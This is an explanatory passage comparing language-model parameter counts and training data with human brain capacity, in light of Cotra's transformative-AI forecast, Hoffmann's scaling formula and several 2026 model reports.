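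Models with far fewer than 10^14 parameters can do a lot of valuable work. This doesn't contradict Cotra's forecast, which is about a model that transforms the world. In 2020 she expected that models trained with quick feedback could automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service and programming, or make it much more efficient. She thought a transformative model would probably also have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. If today's models still fall short of that, we can't infer from them how many parameters it takes.

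Language models have also learned from far more data than any person, which may make up for a smaller size. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with only 8.6 billion parameters that was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 105,000 years to read at the same rate.

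The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their language models can be used to estimate how far data can replace parameters. A network with 10^14 parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, roughly a lifetime of constant reading, would have a prediction error of 2.35. With 10 trillion tokens, a network would need only about 250 million parameters to match that. Both cases are far outside the range that Hoffmann's team tested, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, if a model matches a person after reading a thousand times as much, that doesn't show it could do so with only a person's experience.

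The comparison also depends on which parameters are counted. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 688 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. Li found that the total predicts factual recall better than the number in use, so the total is the better match for the brain's storage. The number in use is more relevant to computation, and it widens the gap between models and brains. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* guesses that the largest model of 2026 has 10 trillion parameters and uses 1.3 trillion at a time, or about 1.3% of 10^14. The same discussion mentions a guess of 240 trillion parameters for a model in 2028, which would be close to Cotra's 3 × 10^14 and allow a much more direct test of that figure.
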